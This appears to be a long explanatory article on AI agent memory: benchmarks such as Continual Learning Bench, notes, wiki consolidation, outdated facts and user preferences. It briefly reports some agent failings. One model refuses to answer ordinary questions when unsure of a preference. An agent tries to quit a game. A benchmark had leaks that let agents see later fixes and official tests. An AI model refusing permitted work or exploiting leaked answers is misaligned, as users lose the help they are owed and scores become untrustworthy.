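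After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge wrong. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier can run an old query, get no error, and report an outdated price. A new column for verified purchases covers only 70% of the office-product reviews. The developers split one date column in two and delete 30% of the original dates.

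A high score alone would not prove that an agent had learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. So Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, stateful and stateless, and calculate its normalised gain:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. If experience makes it worse, the gain is negative.

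In some jobs, no learner could reach 100%. The maximum score for the database job assumes 40 correct answers without any queries, even on the first question, when no learner could know what the columns mean. A gain of 25% is therefore better than it sounds, though it is unclear by how much. Snorkel AI, a company behind the benchmark, is still working on a comparison with people for some of the jobs.

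### Full history against notes, retrieval and a playbook

Asawa and colleagues tested four main ways of carrying experience forward. With full history, the model receives the entire record unless the record is too long for the context window. With a notepad, the model rewrites a set of structured notes at every turn, selecting what to keep, and receives them at the next turn.

Mem0 automates the choice. It extracts facts from each step and compares them with those already in its store, adding, changing or deleting entries as needed. At the next step it retrieves the ten entries that seem most relevant. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of short, scored pieces of advice. It makes small edits to the playbook after each problem, because repeatedly rewriting the whole text tends to remove useful details.

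The main results are below, with 95% error ranges. The cost is for one run through all six jobs. Each system's reward is relative to the same baseline, GPT-5.4 with no experience, so it reflects general ability as well as learning.

| Model | Method | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
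| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of all twelve systems. ACE cost twice as much for a third of the gain, but it ran on a different model, GPT-5.4. Compared with full history on GPT-5.4, it cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain.

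The case against memory systems in general is much weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and full history 20.1%, at nearly the same cost. Mem0's reward was lower, but the error ranges overlap a good deal. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained slightly more than full history, 9.4% against 6.2%, though the difference could be chance. The leaderboard on the page for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives somewhat different figures for the same twelve systems. With GPT-5.4, it shows Mem0 gaining 22.4%, full history 18.9% and the notepad 15.6%, which is twice the notepad's figure in the paper. The evidence suggests that full history is a strong and simple baseline and that ACE was poor value here, but it doesn't show that plain context beats memory.

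Averages also hide large differences between the jobs. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 12.9 points on the database's 40 questions, while full history gained 8.3. On the 90 radio scans, full history gained more, with 26.4 points to Mem0's 14.0. This may be because a database fact such as "Electronics prices are in cents" fits in one entry, while a map of radio channels has to combine many scans. Mem0 retrieved only ten entries at a time, and the full map has thirteen channels. If so, the right kind of memory depends on the job, and an agent with several duties may need more than one kind.

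### What went wrong with the experience

The agents sometimes formed a wrong belief early and held on to it even after learning that their answers were wrong. In the database job, some kept using facts that the migration had made obsolete. Marta's agent could go on adding a correction for late tickets after Porto had started entering them on time, and the database would not report an error.

One agent in the furniture job made the opposite mistake, reacting to its latest score when it could have learned the long-term trend. It learned that its previous forecast had scored 0.945, which is good, but concluded that it had predicted too many king-size beds in New York and flattened the next forecast to about 228 a year. That scored 0.936, and the agent decided it had predicted too few, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 beds in 2040.

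In the disease job, an agent had useful notes but failed to use them. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study did not measure the traits that defined 28 of those groups, though earlier studies had. The agent decided that these definitions belonged to another study and gave all 28 groups the same figures. It scored almost no better than a forecast that ignored the groups.

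Keeping notes can also make an agent perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 poker hands when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 with its notepad. Advice about one opponent can be exactly wrong for the next, which may explain some of the drop.

Asawa and colleagues separate the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its older experience, from the gain on the problems that follow, once it has seen the new situation. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was best at carrying useful knowledge across a change, while full history and Claude Code gained more from recent experience. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change. Marta would probably want an agent that carries knowledge over as well as the notepad does when the firm replaces its database, and that learns from recent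 experience as well as full history does in the weeks after.

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, looked for bad advice by splitting stored knowledge into single claims, removing one at a time, and checking whether the agent then did better on later problems. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three of the six jobs, 12–13% of Mem0's entries and 19–23% of ACE's were clearly harmful. The share reached 26–33% for two systems that turn experience into written skills. Some harmful entries were out of date, while others relied on information that the agent would not have when it needed to use them.

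Their remedy is to require more evidence before the agent uses a broad rule. The agent can immediately use what it has seen directly, such as which column of a table stores order amounts. A broader rule, such as which orders count as revenue, goes into use only after later work has supported it a net three times, with contrary evidence counting against it. The system eventually drops claims that stay below this threshold. This method scored higher overall than full history with all four models they tried, by 0.046 to 0.120 on the benchmark's reward scale.

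In the retest, full history still gained more than Mem0 with all four models, although the difference was tiny with two of them. ACE beat full history with one model, MiniMax-M3. The qualification to the original headline and the strength of full history as a baseline therefore both still hold. Waiting for three pieces of evidence would suit a database with 40 questions better than a weekly report. Marta's agent might need most of a month to treat "put Porto first" as a standing instruction, when asking her would take one message.

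### One history for several jobs

Asawa and colleagues kept the six jobs apart, so a poker player's history contained only poker. An AI coworker, though, might work on a report on Monday, answer a refund question on Tuesday and return to the report a week later. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the six jobs together with 97 simulated banking conversations, keeping each job's problems in order. They used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

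With one shared history, the average gain from full context fell to just 1.5%, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than with no history. Philip and colleagues then added a router, a separate call to the model that reads each new problem and chooses which earlier history to load, or starts a new one, without being told which job the problem came from. The average gain rose to 22.2%, and to 28.0% when the router could also choose among other kinds of memory. This last version cost 65–72% less than the single shared history.

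Part of the improvement may come from having more total space. Each history could hold 100,000 tokens, so the single history had to drop old material from all seven jobs, while each separate history had its own 100,000. The experiment can't fully separate the harm from distracting text from the harm of losing useful text. A firm with a limited context window would face both problems.

The jobs were also easy to tell apart, since estimating survival rates doesn't require experience with poker. Marta's duties overlap much more. When the agent needs the quarrel about the refund total for the report, it might be in the finance history, and the router in this experiment could load only one history at a time.

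Philip and colleagues also found two leaks in the bug-fixing job in the original benchmark's first release. The agent could look up later fixes in the project's own records, and the software added the official tests before the agent began. They closed both leaks, but the first release's results for that job deserve less trust.

Continual Learning Bench has other, more basic limits. Each sequence has between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an employee meets in a year. The June results include no method that changes a model's weights, and no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, although later Claude models have since attempted the database job. None of the six jobs gives the agent a colleague to ask, so they can't test how it would find out something that only people in Porto know. They also don't test whether an agent follows a user's preferences through a long conversation.

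### Puzzles that keep coming back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that compares stored notes with changes to the weights. It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles require no professional knowledge, so a model's training helps less than it would with a database. The agent works through 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. Puzzles that share a rule are spaced apart and use different grids, so the agent has to remember the rule and can't reuse an old answer.

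The agent loses one point for each worked example it chooses to see and one for each wrong answer. It can lose up to eight points on examples and eight on wrong answers, and it loses all 16 if it fails the puzzle. After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze what the agent has learned and test it on new grids with familiar rules, then on 100 unfamiliar rules. The result is the percentage by which experience reduces the points lost. If an agent loses 8 points per puzzle without experience and 6 with it, the reduction is 25%.

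Even a very simple method did fairly well. The software stored every example the agent had paid for and showed it again for free when the rule returned. On familiar rules, this saved 37% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 44% with GLM-5.3 Flash. Lenton and colleagues then tried prime-agent, an agent harness (software that gives a model tools and a place to store notes). It started a new session for each puzzle and let the model decide what to store. Qwen saved nothing measurable and GLM saved 25%. Storing every example, as Patel could have done with his rejected drafts, worked better than letting the agent choose what to keep.

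The agents could learn the rules, but lost them partly because the harnesses stored and loaded notes poorly. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness loaded only six notes per session and chose them without information about which puzzle came next. The model received the right note on 40 of 154 occasions. The same harness kept notes for later sessions only if the agent marked them as global, which GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, never did. Another harness loaded general advice every time, but this made no difference to the cost.

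Detailed instructions solved much of this. When Lenton and colleagues told the models to write a small program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it, the savings on familiar rules rose to 74% with GLM and 62–72% with GPT-6 Luna. But the people who wrote the instructions already knew what kind of knowledge would be worth keeping, and a firm that uses an agent for an unfamiliar job may not.

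No form of notes or saved programs measurably helped on unfamiliar rules, even though the puzzles share many building blocks. Changing the weights did help. Lenton and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM's replies, and it saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. With two users, each with 25 different rules, the saving on unfamiliar rules rose to about 40%, and it did not increase further with four users.

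Part of this improvement came from learning to use the software. Before training, Qwen was so bad at using prime-agent that it solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles with it, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. Afterwards it solved about 50, so it had also become better at the puzzles. Most of the experiments used small models and the easiest set of ARC puzzles. Lenton's employer also builds agent systems of its own. The training needed a stronger model to imitate, which a firm already using the best model available would not have.

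## A company archive, a long game and notes that an agent writes for itself

In the puzzle experiments, agents wrote down good rules and then lost them because the software loaded the wrong notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments on a broader version of the problem, in which a model decides what to write down, reads it in later sessions and sometimes reorganises all its notes in between. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes them in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The models worked on a database, a video game, legal documents and the archive of a software company. The archive experiment is closest to onboarding, because the agents had to learn about a real firm from its files.

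### From raw records to a short index

Anthropic distinguishes four layers of agent memory, which 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary, sets out in a table. Here they are with examples from Marta's report:

| Layer | What it holds | How a later session uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Every request, action and result | The agent searches or rereads them | The whole session in which Marta corrected the Porto figure |
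| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the model chose to write down | The agent opens the relevant file | Porto enters its tickets a day late |
| Linked pages | Knowledge arranged by topic, as in a wiki | The agent follows links from page to page | A page on Porto with links to refunds and the support database |
| Index | A few essential facts and pointers | The software loads it before work begins | Read the Porto page before using Sunday figures |

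Nobody has selected or shortened the raw records, so an agent can check a doubtful note against them. The index, by contrast, is visible to the agent without a search, even if the agent doesn't know there is anything to search for. But a mistake in the index enters every session, and the index has to stay short for the same reasons as any other instruction file. According to 机器之心, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file where the model keeps its own notes.

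In offline consolidation, or dreaming, the model works on all the layers above the raw records. It corrects notes, merges duplicates, builds linked pages, and moves details out of the index, leaving only links to them. Anthropic began offering this to developers in May 2026, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions.

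### Why a note is a prediction

A model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what later sessions will need. When it writes down a rule, it is in effect predicting that the same pattern will come up again, and when it writes down a checked fact, that a later session will use the fact without checking it again.

Suppose a note takes up 50 tokens in every session and saves 5,000 tokens of searching whenever the agent needs it. The note saves tokens overall if the agent needs it in more than one session in a hundred. With a threshold this low, nearly everything would be worth writing down, except that a false note can waste far more than 50 tokens and each extra note makes the others harder to find.

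Anthropic tested how well its models make these predictions on the database job from Continual Learning Bench. Each question started a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After answering, the model received the correct answer and could write a note. It could therefore record a mistake, guess the cause, test the guess, and turn the result into a rule for later questions. According to 机器之心, newer models got further through these steps:

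- Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing. Its folder held scattered files, each with several explanations it had not tested.
- Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote a correction when it had been wrong.
- Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps. Most of its entries contained a rule and how the model knew it was right, together with earlier answers and warnings about traps in the data.
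- Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote verified rules for answering future questions.

An untested guess is dangerous because the agent may take it for a fact in the next session. Marta's agent might write that Porto's Sunday figure is low because few people shop there on Sundays. That is plausible, and if the agent believed it in a later session, it would have no reason to look for late tickets.

박 reports that with memory, scores rose from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5. By Asawa and colleagues' measure, the two newer models gained about 53% of the possible improvement and Opus 5 nearly 60%. Notes narrowed the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from 0.09 to about 0.02, so on this job experience made up for most of the difference between two generations of models.

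The agents received the correct answer after every question, an advantage that few workers have. Marta mostly reads the report and says nothing, so an agent in her firm would need to find its own way to test a guess, for example by comparing Sunday's figure with the same figure two days later.

### What happened when people gave instructions about notes

Anthropic told the models that they had a folder for notes, which was enough to improve the results of Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 considerably. It then tried adding specific rules, one at a time. When the rule was to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory, 机器之心 reports. This is probably because an agent does better on the database job when it reuses what worked. With a note giving the right column, it can skip the whole search instead of just ruling out one wrong column.

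People might well tell an agent to write down its mistakes, since corrections are what they notice. A manager who does this will get a record of how a report went wrong, but not of the version that the directors liked.

Other instructions helped, at least with an older model. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and often didn't test its explanations of what had gone wrong. When Anthropic told it to do both, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). Sonnet 5 read its notes first in nine cases out of ten without a reminder. Instructions seem to help when they make up for something the model fails to do, and to do harm when they stop it from using its own judgement. If so, a firm should retest its instructions whenever it changes models.

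### Ten thousand steps of Pokémon Red

In the database job, an agent answers a few dozen similar questions. Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 video game in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures and wins up to eight badges by beating strong opponents. The game takes many thousands of steps, and something learned early may matter much later. Each model had a folder of notes that it could read and change.

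After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5, from 2026, had written nine files in two folders, plus one at the top level, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every object it picked up and every character it met. Much of this soon went out of date because the game kept changing, and the model spent more and more of its effort on the files. Near step 10,000, according to 机器之心, the model started its fourth "main" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

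Fable 5 left out anything the screen would show again, such as how much money the player had. It wrote down the plans, routes and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost when the session ended. In the top-level file, it kept its current goal, its plans for important battles and its own rules for using memory. The same division makes sense for office work. Marta's agent doesn't need to store the number of complaints, because it can look that up every Monday. It should store her reason for wanting complaints before sales, which isn't in any database.

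The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of notes than it looks, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model in almost every way and would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 with no notes at all. Anthropic could have measured the effect of the notes by giving each model the other's folder and letting both play on. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, because they show directly how an agent can keep records instead of doing the work.

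Even a good set of notes can contain rules that the evidence does not support. Fable 5 used seven balls without catching a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught one immediately, and wrote down a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching a creature depends largely on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered. The rule did little harm in a game, but an agent that relied on equally weak evidence to explain a good week of sales could mislead people for months.

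### A false note and its correction

A false note did serious harm in another part of the same game. The player has to go through Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge. A player who goes over it lands back on the earlier road and has to walk round again.

Claude was using a Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark, and at some point it wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. So when it next left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain and updated its notes to match. A few steps later it went over the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west. The false note was now shaping how Claude interpreted new evidence, which made the mistake harder to discover.

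Anthropic then ran two versions of the experiment, both starting from the folder with the false note. In one version, a model first compared the notes with the raw records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. The agent then walked back to Mount Moon, crossed it and reached the next city. In the other version, the note was left unchanged. 机器之心 reports that the agent retreated to the earlier road three times, tried to stop playing, and went back to a town before the mountain after it received an automatic message to continue. It had not reached the next city when the run ended.

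This case clearly shows how consolidation can help, though it is a single case that Anthropic chose. It worked because the agent had walked past the building, so a careful reader of the records could work out where it was. If everyone in Marta's firm wrongly believes that Sunday's figures are complete, her agent can compare its notes with a year of sessions and still miss the mistake.

Rereading also takes computing time, and more of it as the records grow. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists this among the remaining problems, because an agent cannot keep rechecking every note, and adds that writing notes during a task competes with the task itself. Someone therefore has to decide which notes to recheck, and that choice can go wrong. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models a small set of memories with links to their sources, but let them check only a limited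 number. One of the memories was a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The models often relied on it without following the link. Better rules for choosing what to check restored accurate decisions.

### Learning a company from its archive

In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, a software company, and with it an archive of about 350,000 files. The files contain about 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 420 times. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about ten years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic wrote 25 questions about the archive to test how much its agents could learn from it.

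The agents, all running Opus 5, built a wiki. In each session, they explored files, wrote or corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original documents. Each session continued from the one before, and the agents tracked their work in a shared log. They probably read only part of the archive, since reading all of it in 128 sessions would have taken more than three million tokens per session.

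Anthropic then asked the 25 questions and graded the answers against a list of criteria. With two sessions of consolidation, an agent that had only the wiki met 13% of the criteria. With 128 sessions it met 48%. The other results, which 机器之心 also gives, show what the wiki added to ordinary search:

| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
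| Search only | 53% |
| Search and wiki, least consolidation | 54% |
| Search and wiki, most consolidation | 61% |

Search alone did better than the finished wiki without the preparation that the wiki needed, although the rise from 13% to 48% looks like a new employee getting to know a company. Combining the two met eight percentage points more of the criteria than search alone and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. An agent can use the wiki to learn which project a name belongs to or where a decision was made, then use search to find the exact document.

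Whether the wiki is worth building depends on how often people ask questions. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, building it would take 128 million tokens, and the reduced searching would save that many after 6,400 questions. People at a large firm might ask that many in a week, while those at Marta's would take years. Better answers could justify the wiki sooner, if the eight-point gain includes the questions that matter most.

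Eight points is also a small difference on a 25-question test, amounting to two questions if all counted equally. Scores rose consistently with more consolidation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, Anthropic chose the archive, wrote the questions and tested its own model with a feature it sells, so someone else needs to confirm the exact figures.

As an onboarding test, the experiment covers only the first column of Marta's table, the knowledge that somebody has written down. Anthropic based the questions on the archive, so they could not test tacit knowledge, such as whom to call when a release goes wrong or which of two official procedures people actually follow. Anthropic could have asked people who had worked at Stainless to write questions about tacit knowledge and to answer the original 25. That would show how far 61% is from what an experienced employee knows, and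 how much of the difference no document could supply.

The agent also missed 39% of the criteria on questions about written material. It used a strong model and had the documents, a search tool and 128 sessions of preparation, but still had trouble putting the answers together. This suggests that giving an agent a firm's documents is not enough.

### When linked pages help and when they get in the way

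Anthropic's tests on legal work showed more clearly when a wiki is useful. The tasks came from Harvey LAB, a benchmark in which a model reads a set of documents and writes a legal brief. In one test with 24 questions about mergers, more than half required facts from several documents, and many also needed judgement or arithmetic. Agents with a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for agents with search alone. In another task, each point was usually in a single document that search could find, and the wiki made no clear difference.

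A wiki helps when an agent can connect documents in advance and reuse those connections. To answer Marta's question about why refunds rose in the north, the agent may need the shop records, a supplier's email and the new returns policy. A page that links them would save the agent from finding the connection again each time. If she asks for the date of the returns policy, search is enough.

Consolidation doesn't always make information shorter. In one legal task, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size. 机器之心 compares the wiki to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was as large as the empire it showed. An agent would have done better to read the originals.

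Several agents working on one wiki can also damage it. In a simulated company purchase, agents had to record the terms of a group of contracts, and Anthropic checked the resulting brief for 57 facts. The agents wrote to one table, overwrote one another's entries and left out terms, and the brief contained 41 of the facts. Anthropic then had a model examine the failures and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the next brief contained all 57 facts.

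The improvement came from the same task Anthropic used for scoring, so the perfect result may partly reflect instructions fitted to those contracts. But the two changes make sense in general. Giving each page one author prevents collisions, and quoting exactly preserves words that a summary might drop, such as an "unless" whose absence can reverse a contract's meaning.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product page, says several agents can use one store at the same time without overwriting each other. This need not contradict the experiment. Software can stop two agents from saving the same file at once, but one agent may still open another's finished table later and replace a precise term with a vague one. Preventing that requires a rule about which agents may change what.

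### When a correct note goes out of date

The Mount Moon note was wrong from the start, but many other notes become wrong later, when a price changes or a colleague leaves. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information across sessions and found that researchers had paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to correcting and removing it. An old summary can displace newer evidence if it matches the search better.

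In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm this does by comparing three kinds of agent on tasks where the correct choice suddenly reversed. The first had no memory, the second only added to its memory, and the third could also withdraw entries. After the reversal, the agent without memory succeeded 30.9% of the time, the one that only added entries 21.0%, and the one that could withdraw them 95.0%.

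The explanation is a simple inequality. Let ξ be the chance that an outdated fact appears in the agent's context, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from the memories that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξ × η > b

If an outdated fact appears in 80% of cases and the agent follows it in 60% of those, it causes mistakes in 48% of all cases. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by more than 48 percentage points to make up for that.

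The method gives each entry a key for its subject, such as "when Porto enters tickets", and a value, such as "a day late". It counts the later observations that support the entry, s, and those that conflict with it, f, and estimates whether the entry still holds:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

After eight weeks of support, the Porto entry has a value of 0.90 (9/10). If the shop then enters its tickets on time for three weeks, the value falls only to 0.69 (9/13), because the long history keeps it high even though the entry is now outdated. Zhou and colleagues therefore also look at recent results alone, and withdraw an entry when fewer than 34% of them support it. A withdrawn entry is kept in an archive, outside ordinary searches, in case someone needs to check it or it becomes true again.

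The headline result needs a large qualification because those tests used no language model. Zhou and colleagues used programs with fixed rules to isolate the effect of memory. Such a program can't use a note's age to judge whether it still applies. They also used fixed-rule programs to test changing user preferences, where memory that only added entries scored 13.8% after a reversal and no memory scored 83.7%. In the one setting with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions correctly with everything left in memory and 89.0% with outdated facts removed. This shows that outdated facts hurt a real model, but Zhou and colleagues report no score without memory. Better evidence that memory can be worse than none comes from the poker games in Continual Learning Bench, where Sonnet 4.6 won much less with its notepad than without it.

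Removing outdated facts was also not enough for questions that required several linked facts. The score on those questions was 4%, even with a short history.

### Changes that nobody announces

Changes are easier for an agent to handle when someone states them outright, as in "Porto now enters its tickets on time". At work, people often mention a related fact and leave the listener to infer the change. Suppose a note tells Marta's agent to send questions about Porto to Ana, and a later email congratulates Ana on her new job in Lisbon. The email doesn't mention the note, so the agent has to infer that the note may be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this kind, and the best model scored 55.2%.

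*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) compared several kinds of memory on its own test of changing facts and on STALE, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. Its proposed method, StateGraph, accounts for which facts depend on one another, so a change in one leads to a review of the others.

| Kind of memory | Accuracy on changed facts | Score on STALE |
|---|---|---|
| Search for similar text | 22.4% | 15.0% |
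| Mem0 | 74.3% | 10.3% |
| Full history | 80.2% | 55.7% |
| StateGraph | 84.9% | 75.4% |

Mem0 did nearly as well as the full history when it had to update a fact directly, but almost always failed when the change was only implied. A likely explanation is that it compares new facts with similar old ones, and an email about Lisbon doesn't look much like a note about whom to ask in Porto. The full history includes both, so the model has a chance to connect them. But the histories were short, and the full-history method used only about 6,000 tokens per case. Yen and colleagues found that models get worse at tracking changes as the text gets longer, so the full history's advantage may shrink over a year of work.

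An agent that does recognise a change still has to decide what to do with the old version. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends replacing facts that people revise often, such as addresses and schedules. When a search returned the old and new values together without dates, agents sometimes averaged them or chose the old one. But replacing a fact erases its earlier values. In *PACMI* (2026), a model that rewrote its memories in place found every entry that a change had directly made outdated, but correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier values. Marta would have this problem if the directors asked in June why the report had adjusted Porto's figures in March.

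Each time an agent rewrites a note, it risks losing a detail. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating the same set of facts. One rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it, which led to 959 rewrites. The other rewrote a fact only when new information contradicted it, which led to 301. The second rule gave better results on every measure. An agent should probably replace only what is false, and keep the original records as well.

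### Searching the records directly

If the original records have to be kept anyway, an agent might need little else. Kumar (2026) argues this in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, published on the website of Hatchery, a software company. Kumar let an agent search its complete log and query it like a database, and reports that this equalled or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. Stronger models did better with this method, and dreaming gave them no gain over the logs.

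Every note or summary leaves something out, and the model must predict what will matter because it chooses what to omit before it knows the question. An agent that searches the full log chooses what to use after it knows what it is looking for. The coin tosses that Belcak and colleagues describe are an extreme case of this prediction problem.

Anthropic's results agree with this in part. Search beat the wiki on the Stainless archive, and a wiki added nothing when the answer was in one document. But preparation helped on questions that connect many documents, even with a strong model. An agent's own log may also be easier to search than a company's archive, because it is in one format and the agent was present for everything it records. Both companies have products to sell, and neither has tested its method on the other's tasks.

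The two proposals are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Kumar also wants summaries and other views of the past, as long as the agent derives them from a log that nobody can change. Anthropic keeps the raw records so that an agent can correct its notes. A single weekly report produces about a million tokens of records in a year, so a searchable log and a one-page index would probably be enough for it. An agent that worked for every shop in the chain would have more reason to build a wiki, but it would also have many more notes to keep up to date.

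## Simulated users whose preferences must be remembered and applied

A note that Porto enters its tickets a day late applies whenever the agent uses Sunday's figures. A note about Marta's preferences is harder to use, because she may want one thing in a chat message and the opposite in a report, and she won't mention it each time. Researchers study this with simulated users who reveal their preferences in one conversation and later ask for something without restating them. Models from 2024 mostly ignored such preferences. Newer models can repeat them perfectly but often apply them where they don't belong, and some memory systems rarely supply them at all.

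### "Keep it short"

Suppose the agent sends Marta a twelve-line message about a late delivery, and she replies, "Keep it short." Two months later she asks whether the sofas have reached Porto, and the right answer is one line. The same day she asks for a review of a new 40-page supplier contract. If the agent keeps that short too, it may report the prices and delivery times but leave out a clause that renews the contract for two years unless the firm cancels 90 days in advance.

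To get both right, the agent must first notice that a remark about one message expresses a lasting wish, and then store it with the right scope. "Marta likes brevity" would also apply to the contract, while "Marta wants delivery updates in one line" would not apply to her questions about refunds. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that what is worth storing also differs from user to user. For example, one person asks for a recipe once, while another works on a diet for months.

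Marta doesn't mention length when she asks about the sofas, so the agent has to find the note about short messages without a cue. With the contract, it has to judge whether the note applies. She probably wants short messages because she reads them between meetings, so a three-line summary above the full list of clauses would save her time without hiding anything. If she later starts forwarding the agent's messages to directors who need the background, the agent has to stop applying the note.

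An agent must notice a preference, store it, find it later and judge whether it applies. If the agent got each step right 85% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, it would get all four right only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Asking the agent what Marta prefers would be a poor test of these steps, because the question prompts it to look for the preference and leaves it nothing to judge.

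### Preferences that models could see but ignored

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test with 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. In one pair, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where an ordinary answer would recommend jazz clubs. All the questions work this way, so a model that forgets the preference will probably violate it. Each preference comes in three versions: the user states it outright, reveals it by choosing among options, or mentions it in passing. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

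After only ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed the stated preference less than 10% of the time, even though it was still in the context and a text that short is easy for a model to search. On questions about restaurants for travellers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference 7% of the time. This rose to 91% when Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding it to consider what the user had said, so the model could find and use the preference but usually didn't without a reminder.

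After 300 exchanges, the same reminder no longer helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 5%. By then it probably had trouble finding the preference as well. OpenAI's o1-preview still scored 98% with the reminder. Reminders also caused some models to invent preferences, and one model often refused to answer because it could not identify what the user liked.

### Preferences that models applied everywhere

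These models are now old, and newer ones often make the opposite mistake. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a stored profile of a user and asked them to write formal messages on the user's behalf, for example to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Each profile had about 152 entries, five of which were preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold text or the nickname "Rambo". People had decided in advance which preferences suited which messages, so that a letter about a tax discrepancy, for example, could include bold text but not jokes.

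Every model could recall all the preferences when asked. The results for four of them show how badly they chose among them:

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
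| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

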